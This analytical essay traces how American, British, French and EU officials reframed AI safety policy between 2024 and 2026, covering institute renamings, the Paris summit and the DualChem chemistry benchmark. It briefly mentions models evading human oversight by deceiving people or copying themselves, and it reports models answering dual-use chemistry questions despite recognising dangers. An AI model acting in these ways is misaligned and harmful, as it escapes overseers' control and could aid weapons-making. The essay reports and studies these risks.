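Work on chemical weapons led to a new test in October 2026. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Scale AI, a company that builds AI tests, developed it with the centre, and the government chose the subject. Scale tested roughly 30 frontier models, which answered about half the questions correctly on average. The best reached about 67 percent. The models usually answered even when they identified a possible dangerous use for a question.

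A DualChem score does not show whether a novice could carry out the chemistry, and Scale has a commercial interest in government testing. But the project is good evidence that officials still took the danger seriously, because they could have chosen a less alarming subject.

### Functions kept and lost

The table compares policy under Executive Order 14110 and Biden's related measures with the policy that followed. "Made voluntary" means companies may still share the information but no longer have to.

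| Function | Under Biden | Under Trump | Outcome | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports of safety tests | Developers of the largest models had to report results | Trump revoked the order, and the plan did not restore the duty | Made voluntary | White House |
| Testing agreements | Companies volunteered models for testing | Three more companies signed in May 2026 | Kept and extended | Knowledge Hub Media |
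| Biological, chemical and cyber evaluations | The US institute led tests | CAISI leads tests of "demonstrable risks" | Kept | US Department of Commerce |
| National-security testing taskforce | Officials created it in November 2024 | More than ten agencies take part | Kept and extended | NIST |
| Loss of control | Reports and tests covered deception and malicious acts by models | Officials proposed research on interpretability and control, mainly for defence | Renamed and narrowed | White House |
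| Work on bias | Agencies addressed discrimination by algorithms | Officials look for "ideological bias" | Ended in its earlier form | White House |
| International commitments | The government promised shared research on safety | CAISI resists foreign regulation | Mostly ended | US Department of Commerce |
| Joint testing with Britain | The two institutes worked together | They tested Kimi K3 together | Kept | CAISI |

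The first of the eight rows is especially important. Both administrations let developers decide whether to release a model, but under Trump a developer could keep an alarming test result to itself.

A made-up example shows how this could mislead officials. Suppose that 10 of every 100 new models have a dangerous ability. Developers hand over all 90 safe models for testing, but only 5 of the 10 dangerous ones. The government then tests 95 models and finds danger in

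5 ÷ 95 ≈ 5 percent,

about half the true rate, and the other five dangerous models reach the public without its knowledge. Companies may behave better than this. They often sign agreements before they know how a model will perform, and a firm that hid a serious danger would risk its reputation. Nor did the old rule guarantee honesty, since it relied on tests that companies ran themselves. But a voluntary system is weakest when a company has something to hide.

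The framework for testing frontier models that the White House finalised in August 2026 was also voluntary. The White House had still not released the text in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

### Money, leadership and independence

CAISI had few resources for so many tasks. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News in November 2026, called it "tiny" and put its funding at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget. The American institute had been much poorer than the British one since 2023, so the gap did not begin with Trump. Still, officials wrote in the plan that frontier testing was vital for national defence, and a government that believed this could have afforded to spend more on it.

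The centre also lost two directors in 2026. It dismissed the first within days of hiring him in April, and his successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. Bennet (2026), in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, reported that the head of NIST, Arvind Raman, would fill in. By August members of Congress were asking why the centre had stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed. DualChem, released two months later, came from Scale rather than the centre.

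In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior officials would move to the White House and answer to Kratsios and to Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Some critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or suppress findings to please the industry. Others thought that the centre could gain influence and money by being closer to the president. Both could happen, since a testing body can gain influence inside government while the public learns less from it.

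By then CAISI had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after Trump ordered the government to call AI "super intelligence". Dinner (2026), in *We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself*, found NASA hurrying to obey the same order. The duties in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* match Lutnick's list of June 2025 almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI". Renaming the centre had again barely changed its formal duties, and the changes that affected its work were in staffing, publication and the chain of command.

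Congress could make the centre harder to abolish. In June, the House Science Committee (2026) published the text of a bill that would require the commerce secretary to establish a "Center for AI Security and Innovation" within NIST, which a future secretary could not legally abolish. The proposed name also suggests that legislators found "security" easier to agree on than "safety".

### Did the substance change?

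Several AI policy specialists thought at first that the important work had survived. Chris MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, described the renaming as a "continuation of the Institute's core mission" and saw it as a sign of bipartisan support. Peter Wildeford, an adviser at the think tank IAPS, wrote in its *The Trump Administration's AI Action Plan* that he was pleased the administration was "taking AI security and reliability seriously". LawAI, a legal research institute, welcomed the passages on interpretability and evaluation, and expected all three interpretability recommendations to be useful for frontier AI security.

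These groups wanted to influence the administration, which gave them a reason to judge the plan generously. But they were also well placed to notice omissions, and the provisions they praised are in the text. CAISI's work over the following year mostly supports their assessment on weapons and cyberattacks.

Carvao took the opposite view in July 2025. He saw the renaming as a choice between two visions of AI governance, one of which combined reducing long-term risk with "public accountability". He wrote three weeks before the plan appeared, so he could not consider its sections on biosecurity and control. His point about accountability has held up better than his point about risk, because the government gave up its right to demand test results in 2025 and its testing centre had stopped publishing its own results by late 2026.

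The second reading is also closer to the truth on loss of control. Officials were still willing to fund research that might help, but they no longer described the danger that had made many researchers want it. An agency that has to choose between projects with a budget of $10 million a year will probably start with the risks named in its instructions.

The concerns the administration kept resemble those an official guided by the evidence might have kept. By July 2025 the case for concern had grown most for biological weapons, somewhat for cyberattacks and least for loss of control, and the plan prioritizes them in roughly that order. But biological weapons and cyberattacks are also traditional national security concerns, and a Republican administration might have put them first regardless of the research.

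The reporting duty is more useful for telling these explanations apart. By July, Anthropic and OpenAI had voluntarily announced stricter precautions. An administration following the evidence would then have had more reason than in January to require the same openness from every leading developer, but the plan still presented the repeal of Biden's order as an achievement.

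## Why did the Paris summit and the EU change tone without a change of government?

Emmanuel Macron had been president of France since 2017 when he hosted the Paris AI Action Summit in February 2025, and Ursula von der Leyen had led the European Commission since 2019. In 2023, France signed the Bletchley Declaration and von der Leyen repeated a warning about human extinction from AI. In Paris, both leaders talked mainly about investment and simpler rules. Because both had stayed in office, a change of leadership at home cannot explain the shift, though they may have been reacting to an election elsewhere.

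France had begun to change its tone well before Donald Trump's election victory. EU leaders changed theirs mostly after he took office, but the EU's rules for the most powerful models continued to cover weapons and loss of control.

Neither France nor the EU is a perfect comparison. French voters elected a new National Assembly in the summer of 2024, and Macron appointed three prime ministers that year. The European Parliament moved to the right in June 2024, shortly before it gave von der Leyen a second term. But Macron and von der Leyen both stayed in office, and Macron's personal envoy organised the summit.

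### Seoul, May 2024

Governments first widened the agenda at the AI Seoul Summit, while Joe Biden was still president and Rishi Sunak still prime minister. In the Seoul Declaration, leaders called safety, innovation and inclusivity "interrelated goals". They also noted the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, in which 16 companies, including American, Chinese and French ones, voluntarily promised to identify, assess and manage the risks of their models.

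Catastrophic risk stayed on the agenda alongside the new goals. A day later, ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the EU signed a longer statement that described the danger more precisely than the Bletchley text. They recognised that a model could pose severe risks if it meaningfully helped non-state actors to develop or use chemical or biological weapons, or if it could evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They planned to identify thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe unless reduced, and hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France.

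### When France set its agenda

The leaders in Seoul were already calling the Paris meeting the "AI Action Summit" on 21 May 2024, 168 days before the American election.

In March, Macron had given Anne Bouverot the job of organising the summit, according to a handbook by AFNU (2025), the French United Nations association. Bouverot, an engineer with a doctorate in AI, had just co-chaired the French government's commission on AI. According to Pouget (2024), in *France's AI Summit Is a Chance to Reshape Global Narratives on AI*, the commission's report that month largely dismissed the risks of frontier models as hype, called existential risks hypothetical and argued that such risks should not drive policy. The commission was more worried about the concentration of power over AI, disruption to work and the loss of languages and cultures.

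They also suspected the motives of people who talked about catastrophe. Biden's executive order required American computing providers to report foreign customers who trained powerful models. The commission called this an attempt to slow foreign AI development and reinforce American domination, although Biden had also imposed reporting duties on American developers.

French ministers had acted on similar views even earlier. In late 2023, France turned against binding EU rules for general-purpose models and argued for self-regulation in a joint paper with Germany and Italy. Kraus points out that France itself had proposed bringing such models under the EU's AI Act only 18 months before. This reversal by a sitting government came within weeks of France's signature at Bletchley.

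Bouverot explained the summit's new name in a podcast interview with the Washington AI Network (2024) on 19 July. She said that "safety" tends to focus on the risks and so keeps people from "being on the front foot". "Action" was meant to show that governments were not "just meeting to meet". She wanted to take stock of the companies' existing commitments without seeking new ones. She added that nobody yet knew who would win the American election.

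Five contact groups started work that summer, each on one theme: AI in the public interest, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. Neuillé (2025), in *From Safety To Action*, found that the trust theme continued the discussions of Bletchley and Seoul but was no longer the main one. Four French institutions and a think tank also consulted academics and civil society for the summit. The consultation opened on 18 September, according to *AI and Democracy*, the page announcing it. France had therefore chosen the summit's name, themes and organiser before Trump's election.

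The reasons Bouverot gave were mostly about growth and participation. On 5 February 2025 she told members of the French parliament that Macron had decided to hold the summit more than a year earlier, and that it had a clear economic aim, to put France and Europe on the world map of AI (Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 31* (2025)). She made one claim about evidence shortly before the summit, when she was asked about AI escaping human control and said, "There's no evidence of that risk today."

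This was close to what Yoshua Bengio's panel of experts had just concluded about existing systems. But it was a poor reason to leave the subject off the agenda, because the same experts disagreed widely about later systems. It also had no bearing on biological weapons, where the evidence had grown more worrying since September. France's position did not change with the research. French officials adopted it before the reassuring trials of early 2024 and kept it after OpenAI's o1 had made those trials look out of date.

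French officials were still willing to study the danger, but they did not want to make it the focus of an international meeting. Neuillé notes that France issued a joint declaration with China in May 2024 that addressed safety and existential risks, and that it announced INESIA, its equivalent of an AI safety institute, a week before the summit.

### What the Paris statement left out

Fifty-eight countries, the EU and the African Union Commission signed the summit's statement, according to the text and list of signatories that the Prime Minister of Canada published. The signatories set out six priorities: wider access to AI, trustworthy AI, innovation without market concentration, good effects on work, sustainability and international cooperation. They called several times for AI to be "safe", praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits, and noted the voluntary commitments made there. They used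 the word "risks" once, in a promise to keep addressing the risks of AI "to information integrity".

The table compares the statement with the texts that leaders and ministers had signed in Seoul less than nine months earlier.

| Subject | Seoul, May 2024 | Paris, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Severe risk if a model helps non-state actors | Not mentioned |
| Escape from human oversight | Severe risk | Not mentioned |
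| Thresholds for severe risk | Proposals planned before Paris | Not mentioned |
| AI safety institutes | Leaders supported creating or expanding them | Not mentioned |
| Work | Ministers welcomed efforts to retrain workers | A network of observatories to study AI's effects on jobs |
| Energy and environment | Developers encouraged to consider their footprint | An observatory with the International Energy Agency |

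The missing thresholds are the most telling omission, since ministers in Seoul had named the Paris summit as their target date. They had also looked forward to the final version of Bengio's report "ahead of the AI Action Summit". It came out 12 days before the summit opened, with more worrying findings than the interim edition, but the signatories did not mention it.

Some of the apparent change of mind between Bletchley and Paris was only a change of host. The host of a summit chooses the themes and usually writes the first draft, and the guests sign if they find the result acceptable. Britain wanted a meeting about safety, while France, which had signed Britain's text as a guest, wanted a different focus. Of the 27 countries whose ministers signed in Seoul, 21 also signed in Paris, including Japan, Germany, India and Australia, and most of them had not changed government in between. Their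 signatures in Paris do not show that they had stopped worrying about pathogens.

A member of the Paris summit's steering committee wrote in Partnership on AI's *AI Action Summit* that France "chose to move away from the safety focus" of the earlier meetings. In their press kit, the organisers still called safety and security "central to trust", but they treated trust as a means of achieving AI in the public interest.

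The drafting dates leave a little room for American influence. According to the Council of the EU's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025), the Commission showed drafts to member states on 14, 21 and 31 January and submitted the final version on 4 February. Trump took office on 20 January, between the first draft and the second, so negotiators could have cut passages to please him. The Council's *End of Written Procedure* (2025) confirms that all the EU's delegations had approved the text by the evening of 6 February, five days before Vance spoke, so his speech came too late to affect it.

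### The American and British refusals

The United States and Britain both declined to sign the declaration, apparently for opposite reasons. BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* reported that Britain had concerns about national security and "global governance". A government spokesperson said Britain agreed with much of the text but thought it offered too little "practical clarity" on governance and said too little about the harder questions AI poses for national security. Five months later Twycross (2025), a minister in the culture department, repeated these reasons in a letter to a member of the House of Lords and added that Britain had signed the summit's agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity.

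The Americans gave no official explanation, according to the Law Gazette. *France's AI Action Summit*, from the American think tank CSIS, cites reports that they disliked the emphasis on multilateralism and the references to inclusivity and diversity. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British think tank RUSI, mentions widespread speculation that the language on diversity was a factor.

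The British complaint has some substance, since the statement does not mention that AI might help someone build a weapon or attack a computer network. It is harder to say whether the complaint was the real reason Britain refused to sign. Silicon UK's *US, UK Refuse To Sign AI Declaration* quotes Keir Starmer's spokesperson as saying that Britain was "not aware of the US reasons or position". It also reports a government source's denial that Britain was trying to please Washington, but ministers would have denied this whether or not it was true.

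Several other governments did not sign the Paris statement. According to RUSI, "multiple" countries from the Bletchley process had refused to sign by the end of the day. Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye had all signed the ministerial statement in Seoul but are not among the Paris signatories. They may have objected to the text, or not sent anyone with the authority to sign it.

### The European Commission

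In September 2023 von der Leyen, quoting the Center for AI Safety's statement, told the European Parliament that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Even then she did not conclude that companies needed strict rules. AlgorithmWatch, a campaign group, points out in its critical essay *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* that she praised American companies' voluntary rules seconds later.

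In her speech in Paris on 11 February 2025, von der Leyen presented AI as a race that Europe could still win. She announced a plan to mobilise €200 billion for AI, defended the AI Act as a way of making AI safe and trusted, and promised to cut red tape. She did not repeat the warning about extinction. DW reported that Macron, in his closing address, also favoured less red tape but said regulation was needed if people were to trust AI.

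On the same day, the Commission listed its proposed AI liability directive for withdrawal, saying it saw no prospect of agreement. The directive, proposed in 2022, would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to win compensation in court. The timing probably had little to do with Vance's attack on European regulation, because the Commission prepares its annual work programme over many weeks. Kraus also notes that France had questioned the directive well before Trump's election.

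In November 2025 the Commission went further and proposed a simplification package, the digital omnibus, which would delay the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, such as those that employers use to select job applicants, by up to 16 months. Some national leaders had already wanted a pause, including Sweden's prime minister, in office since 2022, who had called for one in the first half of the year.

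Both measures mainly concern everyday harms, such as discrimination or a faulty product. The part of EU policy closest to catastrophic risk is the code of practice for general-purpose AI, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Its safety and security chapter applies to models with "systemic risk", and the AI Act presumes that any model above the EU's computing threshold has such risk. Developers who sign it must assess four dangers in each of these models: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

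Companies can choose whether to sign the code of practice, but the AI Act requires them to assess and reduce systemic risks either way. EU legislators had copied Bletchley's phrase about unintended issues of control into the Act's preamble. The White House published an action plan that treated loss of control only as a research topic, and in the same month European officials set out an expectation that developers would test for it.

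The code is limited evidence of what European leaders believed in 2025, because it implements the AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024. Undoing a law takes a new proposal and a vote, so it can stay in force after political views change. Still, the code kept loss of control as a risk, even though the Commission was promising companies relief elsewhere and could have pressed the experts to drop it as too speculative.

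### Studies of EU language

Speeches are easy to cherry-pick, so a systematic count would help. *Post-GPT Policy* (Kajava, Öhman and colleagues, 2025), from the International AAAI Conference on Web and Social Media, comes closest. It examines how the discussion of risk in EU policy documents and media articles shifted around the release of ChatGPT and the introduction of the AI Act.

Kajava and colleagues combined close reading with a technique called guided BERTopic. The software turns each passage into a list of numbers, giving similar numbers to passages with similar meanings. It then groups similar passages into topics and labels each topic with its most distinctive words. In the guided version, researchers supply some words in advance to steer the grouping towards subjects they care about. The team found an emphasis on cybersecurity, unequal access to computing power between regions,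 education and AI literacy, and the effects of risks that occur at scale.

Extinction and loss of control are not among these headline findings, which suggests that von der Leyen's warning was never typical of how Europeans discussed AI risk. If so, the EU's tone changed less than her speech implies. But the method measures how much people write about a subject, not how serious they think it is. A single clause in a law can impose more obligations than a hundred pages about AI literacy. The study is also built around ChatGPT and the AI Act, so it cannot separate the effect of an election from that of new evidence or lobbying.

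Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering AI Governance Themes in EU Policies using BERTopic and Thematic Analysis*, used the same software to analyse eight EU documents from 2019 to 2025. They found a shift from "aspirational ethical AI" to "operationalised legal AI", with steady attention to risk and less to the environment and the future of work. The types of document probably explain part of this shift. The four early documents are guidelines and recommendations from an expert group, and the four later ones are the AI Act and texts that implement it, so one would expect more about enforcement even if nobody had changed their mind. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026), which also covers documents from international bodies outside the EU, reports the same move towards compliance.

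A larger study helps test whether Brussels dropped safety. For *Tracing the Moving Target*, Deoda and Natani searched the EU's legal database for 15 phrases and collected more than 500 documents from January 2018 to April 2025. "Trustworthy AI" was by far the most common phrase and peaked in 2021, when the Commission proposed the AI Act. "Safe AI" appeared every year from 2019, always in small numbers. The documents show no collapse in official vocabulary in early 2025, but the data stop less than three months after Trump took office, and a search for "safe AI" would miss a passage about systemic risk or biological weapons.

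### The G7, and whether American pressure explains the rest

The G7 fits the electoral explanation best. In 2023 it issued a code of conduct that covered testing for biological threats and for models that could replicate themselves. In June 2025 the leaders of its seven member democracies and the EU met in Canada and issued a statement on AI for prosperity. Kraus found that the statement did not contain the word "safety" and that the main worries in it were strain on power grids and missing out on the technology.

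However, the United States, Britain and Germany all changed government between the publication of that code and June 2025, so the G7 cannot serve as a comparison group. Its leaders also issue such statements by consensus, so one member can keep a word out, and the Trump administration had made clear that it disliked this one. The statement is therefore weak evidence of what Japan or Italy would have written alone.

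This suggests that elections could still explain the change, if one election was enough and other governments adjusted to the winner. Kraus reports that Trump threatened tariffs over foreign digital rules in February 2025 and that his administration lobbied against putting the AI Act into effect, which gave them reasons to adjust. If so, the softening should have come after November 2024 and been strongest where Washington had a veto or could do economic harm. Governments should also have given way first on the points Washington objected to most.

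The G7 statement meets all three criteria. The timing of the simplification package fits, and the package relaxes rules that American officials disliked, but many Europeans had been asking for the same relief to make Europe more competitive.

France's change of tone began more than a few months too early to be explained by the change of government in Washington. In 2024, Macron's government was moving away from the language of catastrophe while Biden's officials were still pressing for attention to frontier risks. Pouget saw French policy as partly a reaction against what he called American and British securitisation, the practice of presenting an issue as a threat to national security so that exceptional measures seem justified.

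The Paris statement also does not read like an attempt to please Trump. Its signatories endorsed gender equality, linguistic diversity, sustainability and a long list of UN initiatives, and the United States did not sign. A negotiator who wanted an American signature in January 2025 would have cut those passages first.

Trump's election may still have affected the outcome in Paris indirectly. Biden's officials had helped to put weapons and deception into the Seoul texts, and they might have asked for a paragraph on them again. With Biden out of office, that language had lost its strongest advocate. This is plausible, but it could only help explain why nobody stopped France, not why France made its choice.

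The electoral explanation therefore holds for the United States and probably for the G7, partly explains the Commission's actions in 2025, and fails for France. Every foreign leader's change of tone after November 2024 is hard to attribute to Trump's victory, because the EU kept the risk of loss of control in a code that implements a law Washington was lobbying against.

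## Why did Britain rename its institute seven months after its election?

Labour came to power in Britain in July 2024 promising stricter rules for frontier AI than the Conservatives had adopted, and it initially kept both the AI Safety Institute and its name. The name and framing changed in February 2025, with Labour and Keir Starmer still in office, so the British election cannot directly explain the change. The government probably made it partly to get on with the new American administration, although ministers never gave that as a reason and the institute continued to study the most serious dangers.

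### What Labour promised

In its election manifesto, which Computer Weekly quoted, Labour promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". It also promised to ban the creation of sexually explicit deepfakes and to open a Regulatory Innovation Office to help regulators approve new technology faster.

Peter Kyle had been more specific in opposition. In February 2024 he said a Labour government would bring in a statutory code requiring AI companies to share their test data, according to the law firm Bird & Bird's *Labour's plans for AI regulation in the King's speech*. Companies had agreed at Bletchley to let governments test their models, but no law obliged them to.

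The promise became vaguer once Labour was in office. In the King's Speech of 17 July, ministers said they would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for developers of the most powerful models. Reuters' *Britain's new government aims to regulate most powerful AI models* (2024) reported that the speech included more than 35 bills but no specific law on AI. Bird & Bird found nothing in the speech or its briefing notes about what the requirements would be.

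Ritchie and colleagues don't regard this as a radical departure from Conservative policy, since Rishi Sunak's government had already conceded that all countries would eventually want mandatory rules. But Labour was the first to say it would replace voluntary commitments with binding ones. If elections drove official concern about AI, Britain's election should have increased it.

Labour's policy also went against the evidence twice. The party promised binding rules weeks after Yoshua Bengio's panel published its interim report, when most new findings were reassuring. It postponed the rules in early 2025, after OpenAI's o1 had increased concern about biological weapons.

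### Growth before rules

Ministers were hesitating over AI regulation well before the institute was renamed. Kyle said in 2024 that he was dealing with companies that spent more on innovation than the entire British state, and that this called for "a sense of statecraft", as governments use with other countries. He wanted laws flexible enough to give new inventions "a soft landing". Ritchie and colleagues suggest that the government feared losing investment, especially from American companies, which could easily go elsewhere.

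The Regulatory Innovation Office opened in October 2024 with the message that Britain was "open for business". In January 2025 the government replaced the head of the competition regulator, whose plans for promoting growth it thought were too weak.

Labour had also asked Matt Clifford, a technology investor who had led the preparations for Bletchley under Sunak, to find ways for Britain to benefit from AI. In the resulting AI Opportunities Action Plan, Clifford proposed more investment in computing infrastructure, a workforce with better technical skills and an active search for problems that AI could solve. He also wanted the government to keep supporting the institute's tests of AI models. In the plan's introduction, Kyle wrote that Britain had a responsibility to lead in seizing the opportunities of AI, "as we have done on AI safety".

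The government published the plan on 13 January 2025, a week before Donald Trump took office, and Clifford had begun work on it months earlier. The government had therefore begun to turn towards growth before there was a Trump administration to please. Ministers were then still using the word "safety" with pride.

### The press release, the letter and the statement

Kyle announced the new name on 14 February at the Munich Security Conference, an annual meeting on defence and foreign policy. The UK government mentioned growth in the title of its press release and presented the change as part of its Plan for Change, Starmer's programme for government. The word "safety" appears in the release only as part of the institute's old name.

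The institute gained a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office on crimes such as fraud and using AI to make images of child sexual abuse. The institute would also work with the defence ministry's science laboratory to assess frontier AI. The same day, the government announced an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services and scientific research.

Ministers were inconsistent about how much was changing. Kyle said the institute's work would stay the same, but the press release also called the announcement a "reset" and the institute "revitalised". Ian Hogarth, who chaired it, said its focus "from the start has been on security". That was only partly true. Its first published tests had already leaned towards security, but its original remit had included bias and misinformation.

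Ten days later Kyle explained the renaming to Parliament in a letter to Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chaired the Commons science committee, and in a written statement to both Houses, published on the UK Parliament website as *AI Security Institute* (2025). The table compares the three texts.

| Subject | Press release, 14 February | Letter, 24 February | Written statement, 24 February |
|---|---|---|---|
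| Reason for the name | A focus on serious risks with security implications | The same focus, and public expectations | The priorities staff had "always focussed on" |
| Bias and freedom of speech | Outside the institute's focus | Outside its focus, and other teams in the department handle bias | The same as the letter |
| Recent growth in dangerous capabilities | Not mentioned | A clear upward trend over 18 months | Not mentioned |
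| Dangers from AI models themselves | Not mentioned | Mentioned, citing the 2025 international report | Mentioned, citing the same report |
| Whose models to test | Not mentioned | All models, "open or closed" | The same, with praise for American companies |
| Growth | In the title and throughout | A brief mention of AI's opportunities | "Wealth and prosperity" for citizens |

Kyle (2025) wrote in his letter that risks might come from malicious users but also "from the models themselves", without people directing them, and that the country must not ignore this. He used almost the same words in the statement, and added that the institute would be critical to dealing with the problem. This corrected the impression, given by the press release alone, that the British government now cared about people misusing AI and no longer about AI escaping control.

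### What part the evidence played

Kyle knew the international report well, having co-written its foreword, and he described its warning fairly. The report came out 16 days before he spoke in Munich. If it had persuaded him to change the institute's name, the press release would probably have mentioned it, since an independent scientific report would have been a good justification. It didn't, but that isn't conclusive, because press releases leave things out.

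More importantly, the evidence he cited does not support the name change. A warning that AI systems might cause harm without human direction is a reason to keep the word "safety", because "security" usually implies an enemy. The upward trend in capabilities was a good reason to give the institute more staff or stronger powers, but not to rename it.

The report also does not support the exclusions. In *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety*, an article for the international law blog Opinio Juris, Mando Rachovitsa notes that Bengio's panel listed bias alongside loss of control among the risks from malfunctioning AI. Kyle could reasonably have thought one of these more dangerous than the other, but he would then have been applying his own priorities to the report's list.

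So the evidence probably helped protect the institute's work on weapons, cyberattacks and control at a time when ministers wanted to talk about growth, but it does little to explain the new name.

### Washington, growth and a narrower remit

The circumstantial case for American influence is strong. Kyle announced the new name 25 days after Trump's inauguration and three days after Vice President JD Vance's speech in Paris. Computer Weekly's *Government renames AI Safety Institute and teams up with Anthropic* noted that the announcement came soon after the United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris statement.

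The subjects ministers excluded from the institute's work are better evidence of why they renamed it than the date is. Trump and Vance had attacked AI policy most often over bias and censorship. The institute had never regulated speech, so ministers had little need to rule out that role unless they were answering an accusation.

The strength of this evidence depends on how likely ministers were to use the same wording without American pressure. Suppose they had a 60 percent chance of mentioning freedom of speech if they wanted to reassure Washington, and a 15 percent chance if they only wanted to focus the institute's work. The wording would then be four times as likely under the first motive. But British critics of online censorship could have given ministers a domestic reason to mention it. If that raised the lower figure to 40 percent, the ratio would fall to 1.5, and the wording would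 be fairly weak evidence.

More tellingly, Rachovitsa reports that Britain and the United States proposed renaming the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which links such bodies around the world, and the other members refused. Britain had no obvious domestic reason to rename an international network. Yet Rachovitsa also found that Britain helped lead the network's second and third joint tests of AI models, in which the United States took no part. British ministers seem to have followed Washington more closely on terminology than on the institutes' work.

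The British government can't have been copying an American name, because the US institute kept "safety" in its title for more than three months after the British change. If Kyle was trying to please the Trump administration, he was guessing at what it wanted, though Vance's speech had made that fairly easy.

American influence is better documented for the delay of the AI safety bill than for the renaming. TechRepublic's *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill* repeats a Guardian report, based on anonymous Labour sources, that ministers would not publish the bill before the summer of 2025 because they wanted to please the Trump administration. Onwurah also asked whether the bill's absence was a response to criticism by Vance and Elon Musk. The sources may have had their own reasons to embarrass the government, but their account is still the most direct testimony about motive. It concerns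 the bill, though, and ministers could have had a different motive for changing the institute's name.

The growth agenda explains much of the presentation, including the press release's title and the decision to announce the Anthropic agreement on the same day. It also explains why ministers were wary of binding rules, which might cost companies money. The old name cost companies nothing, so a government that wanted investment had no commercial need to change it. "Security" may have sounded more compatible with optimism. Kyle argued that the country could seize the benefits of AI only if it reduced the risks, and voters are used to hearing governments promise both prosperity and security.

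Ministers gave a more flattering explanation, that the institute was concentrating on the most serious risks. This has some merit. Few people can test whether a model could help someone misuse pathogens, and other parts of Kyle's department already worked on bias, for instance through the Fairness Innovation Challenge. An institute with a limited number of specialists might sensibly leave bias to others.

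The government removed discrimination and other everyday harms from the remit, but it added others, including fraud and child abuse images. Those crimes are serious, but they are no closer than a biased hiring tool to mass deaths or the collapse of vital systems. Kyle separated crime and national security from questions of fairness and speech, rather than catastrophic risks from lesser ones.

The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the technology industry, had a different objection. In a statement on the renaming, its chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf (2025), took the partnership with the defence laboratory as a sign that Britain was turning towards the military use of frontier AI. Khlaaf welcomed the prospect that the institute would study the dangers of such use, but warned against superficial checks "under the banner of security" that would approve systems before they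 were ready. Khlaaf also argued that testing needed to be insulated from industry partnerships.

The institute depended on companies for access to their models, and the government had just announced a partnership with one of them. This is a reason to watch for conflicts of interest, but it does not show that testers had softened a finding. The institute's later warnings about AI make it unlikely that it came to approve companies' models without proper scrutiny.

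### Did the work change?

Kyle's claim of continuity is largely true of catastrophic risk. It is much less true of the institute's work on society.

The institute's funding suggests that the government still valued its work. According to the Associated Press, the institute received around $80 million a year in 2026, about eight times as much as the American centre. Its original £100 million was a founding sum, so the two amounts can't be compared directly. The total also doesn't show how the institute divided the money between, say, work on weapons and work on fraud.

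The institute's technical work remained similar to what it did before February 2025. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities by testing frontier models before release. They add that several other national institutes, including the American one, run such tests with Inspect, the British institute's free software. Both wrote as supporters of the institute who wanted it to do more.

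In October 2026, the AI Security Institute still described its goal as making advanced AI "safe, secure and beneficial", and its Frontier AI Trends Report appeared at the top of its website. Its researchers had also compared the hacking abilities of open-weight and closed models, and found that two leading Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

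That gap matters for catastrophic misuse because the narrower it is, the less time defenders have to prepare. It is also shorter than the eight months the American centre estimated for DeepSeek V4 Pro overall, so defenders may have less warning for cyberattacks than for AI in general.

The clearest evidence on loss of control is de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), whose publication the institute announced on 30 November 2026. Henry de Zoete was the institute's director and Nate Burnikell its director of research. Self (2026) quotes long passages of the letter in *Burnham: AI is nearing a 'dangerous tipping point'*, an article for Politics.co.uk. The directors were "highly uncertain" but believed that AI might advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. They found no reliable evidence that existing safety techniques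 would work for substantially more capable systems.

They were also worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without human involvement. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes them as writing that this prospect had "come a lot closer in recent months".

Twenty-one months after the name change, the institute's leaders warned the prime minister in a letter about the danger that the press release had left out, so they can't have understood "security" as a ban on the subject. The letter isn't a research result, however, and it doesn't show how many of the institute's staff worked on control.

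Work on social harms fared worse. Rachovitsa found that the institute had replaced "societal impacts" with "societal resilience" in its public materials and removed phrases such as "unequal outcomes" and "public accountability". These edits show that Kyle was serious about excluding bias.

Rachovitsa goes too far, though, in concluding that Britain was erasing the expertise of AI safety. The article uses "AI security" in its older technical sense, but under ministers' definition most of the institute's earlier tests still counted as AI security. Rachovitsa also expected the new research agenda to leave little room for studying AI's influence on people, but the institute has since published large experiments in *Science* on how chatbots persuade people.

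### The bill and the institute in late 2026

Andy Burnham replaced Starmer as prime minister in July 2026, a change of leader within the governing party like Sunak's arrival in 2022. Burnham inherited a promise that Labour had not kept. In September a government spokesperson said nobody should assume existing rules would "always be sufficient", according to Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026). In October, Breese's *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (2026) reported that ministers were struggling to agree on how far new rules should go and which risks they should address.

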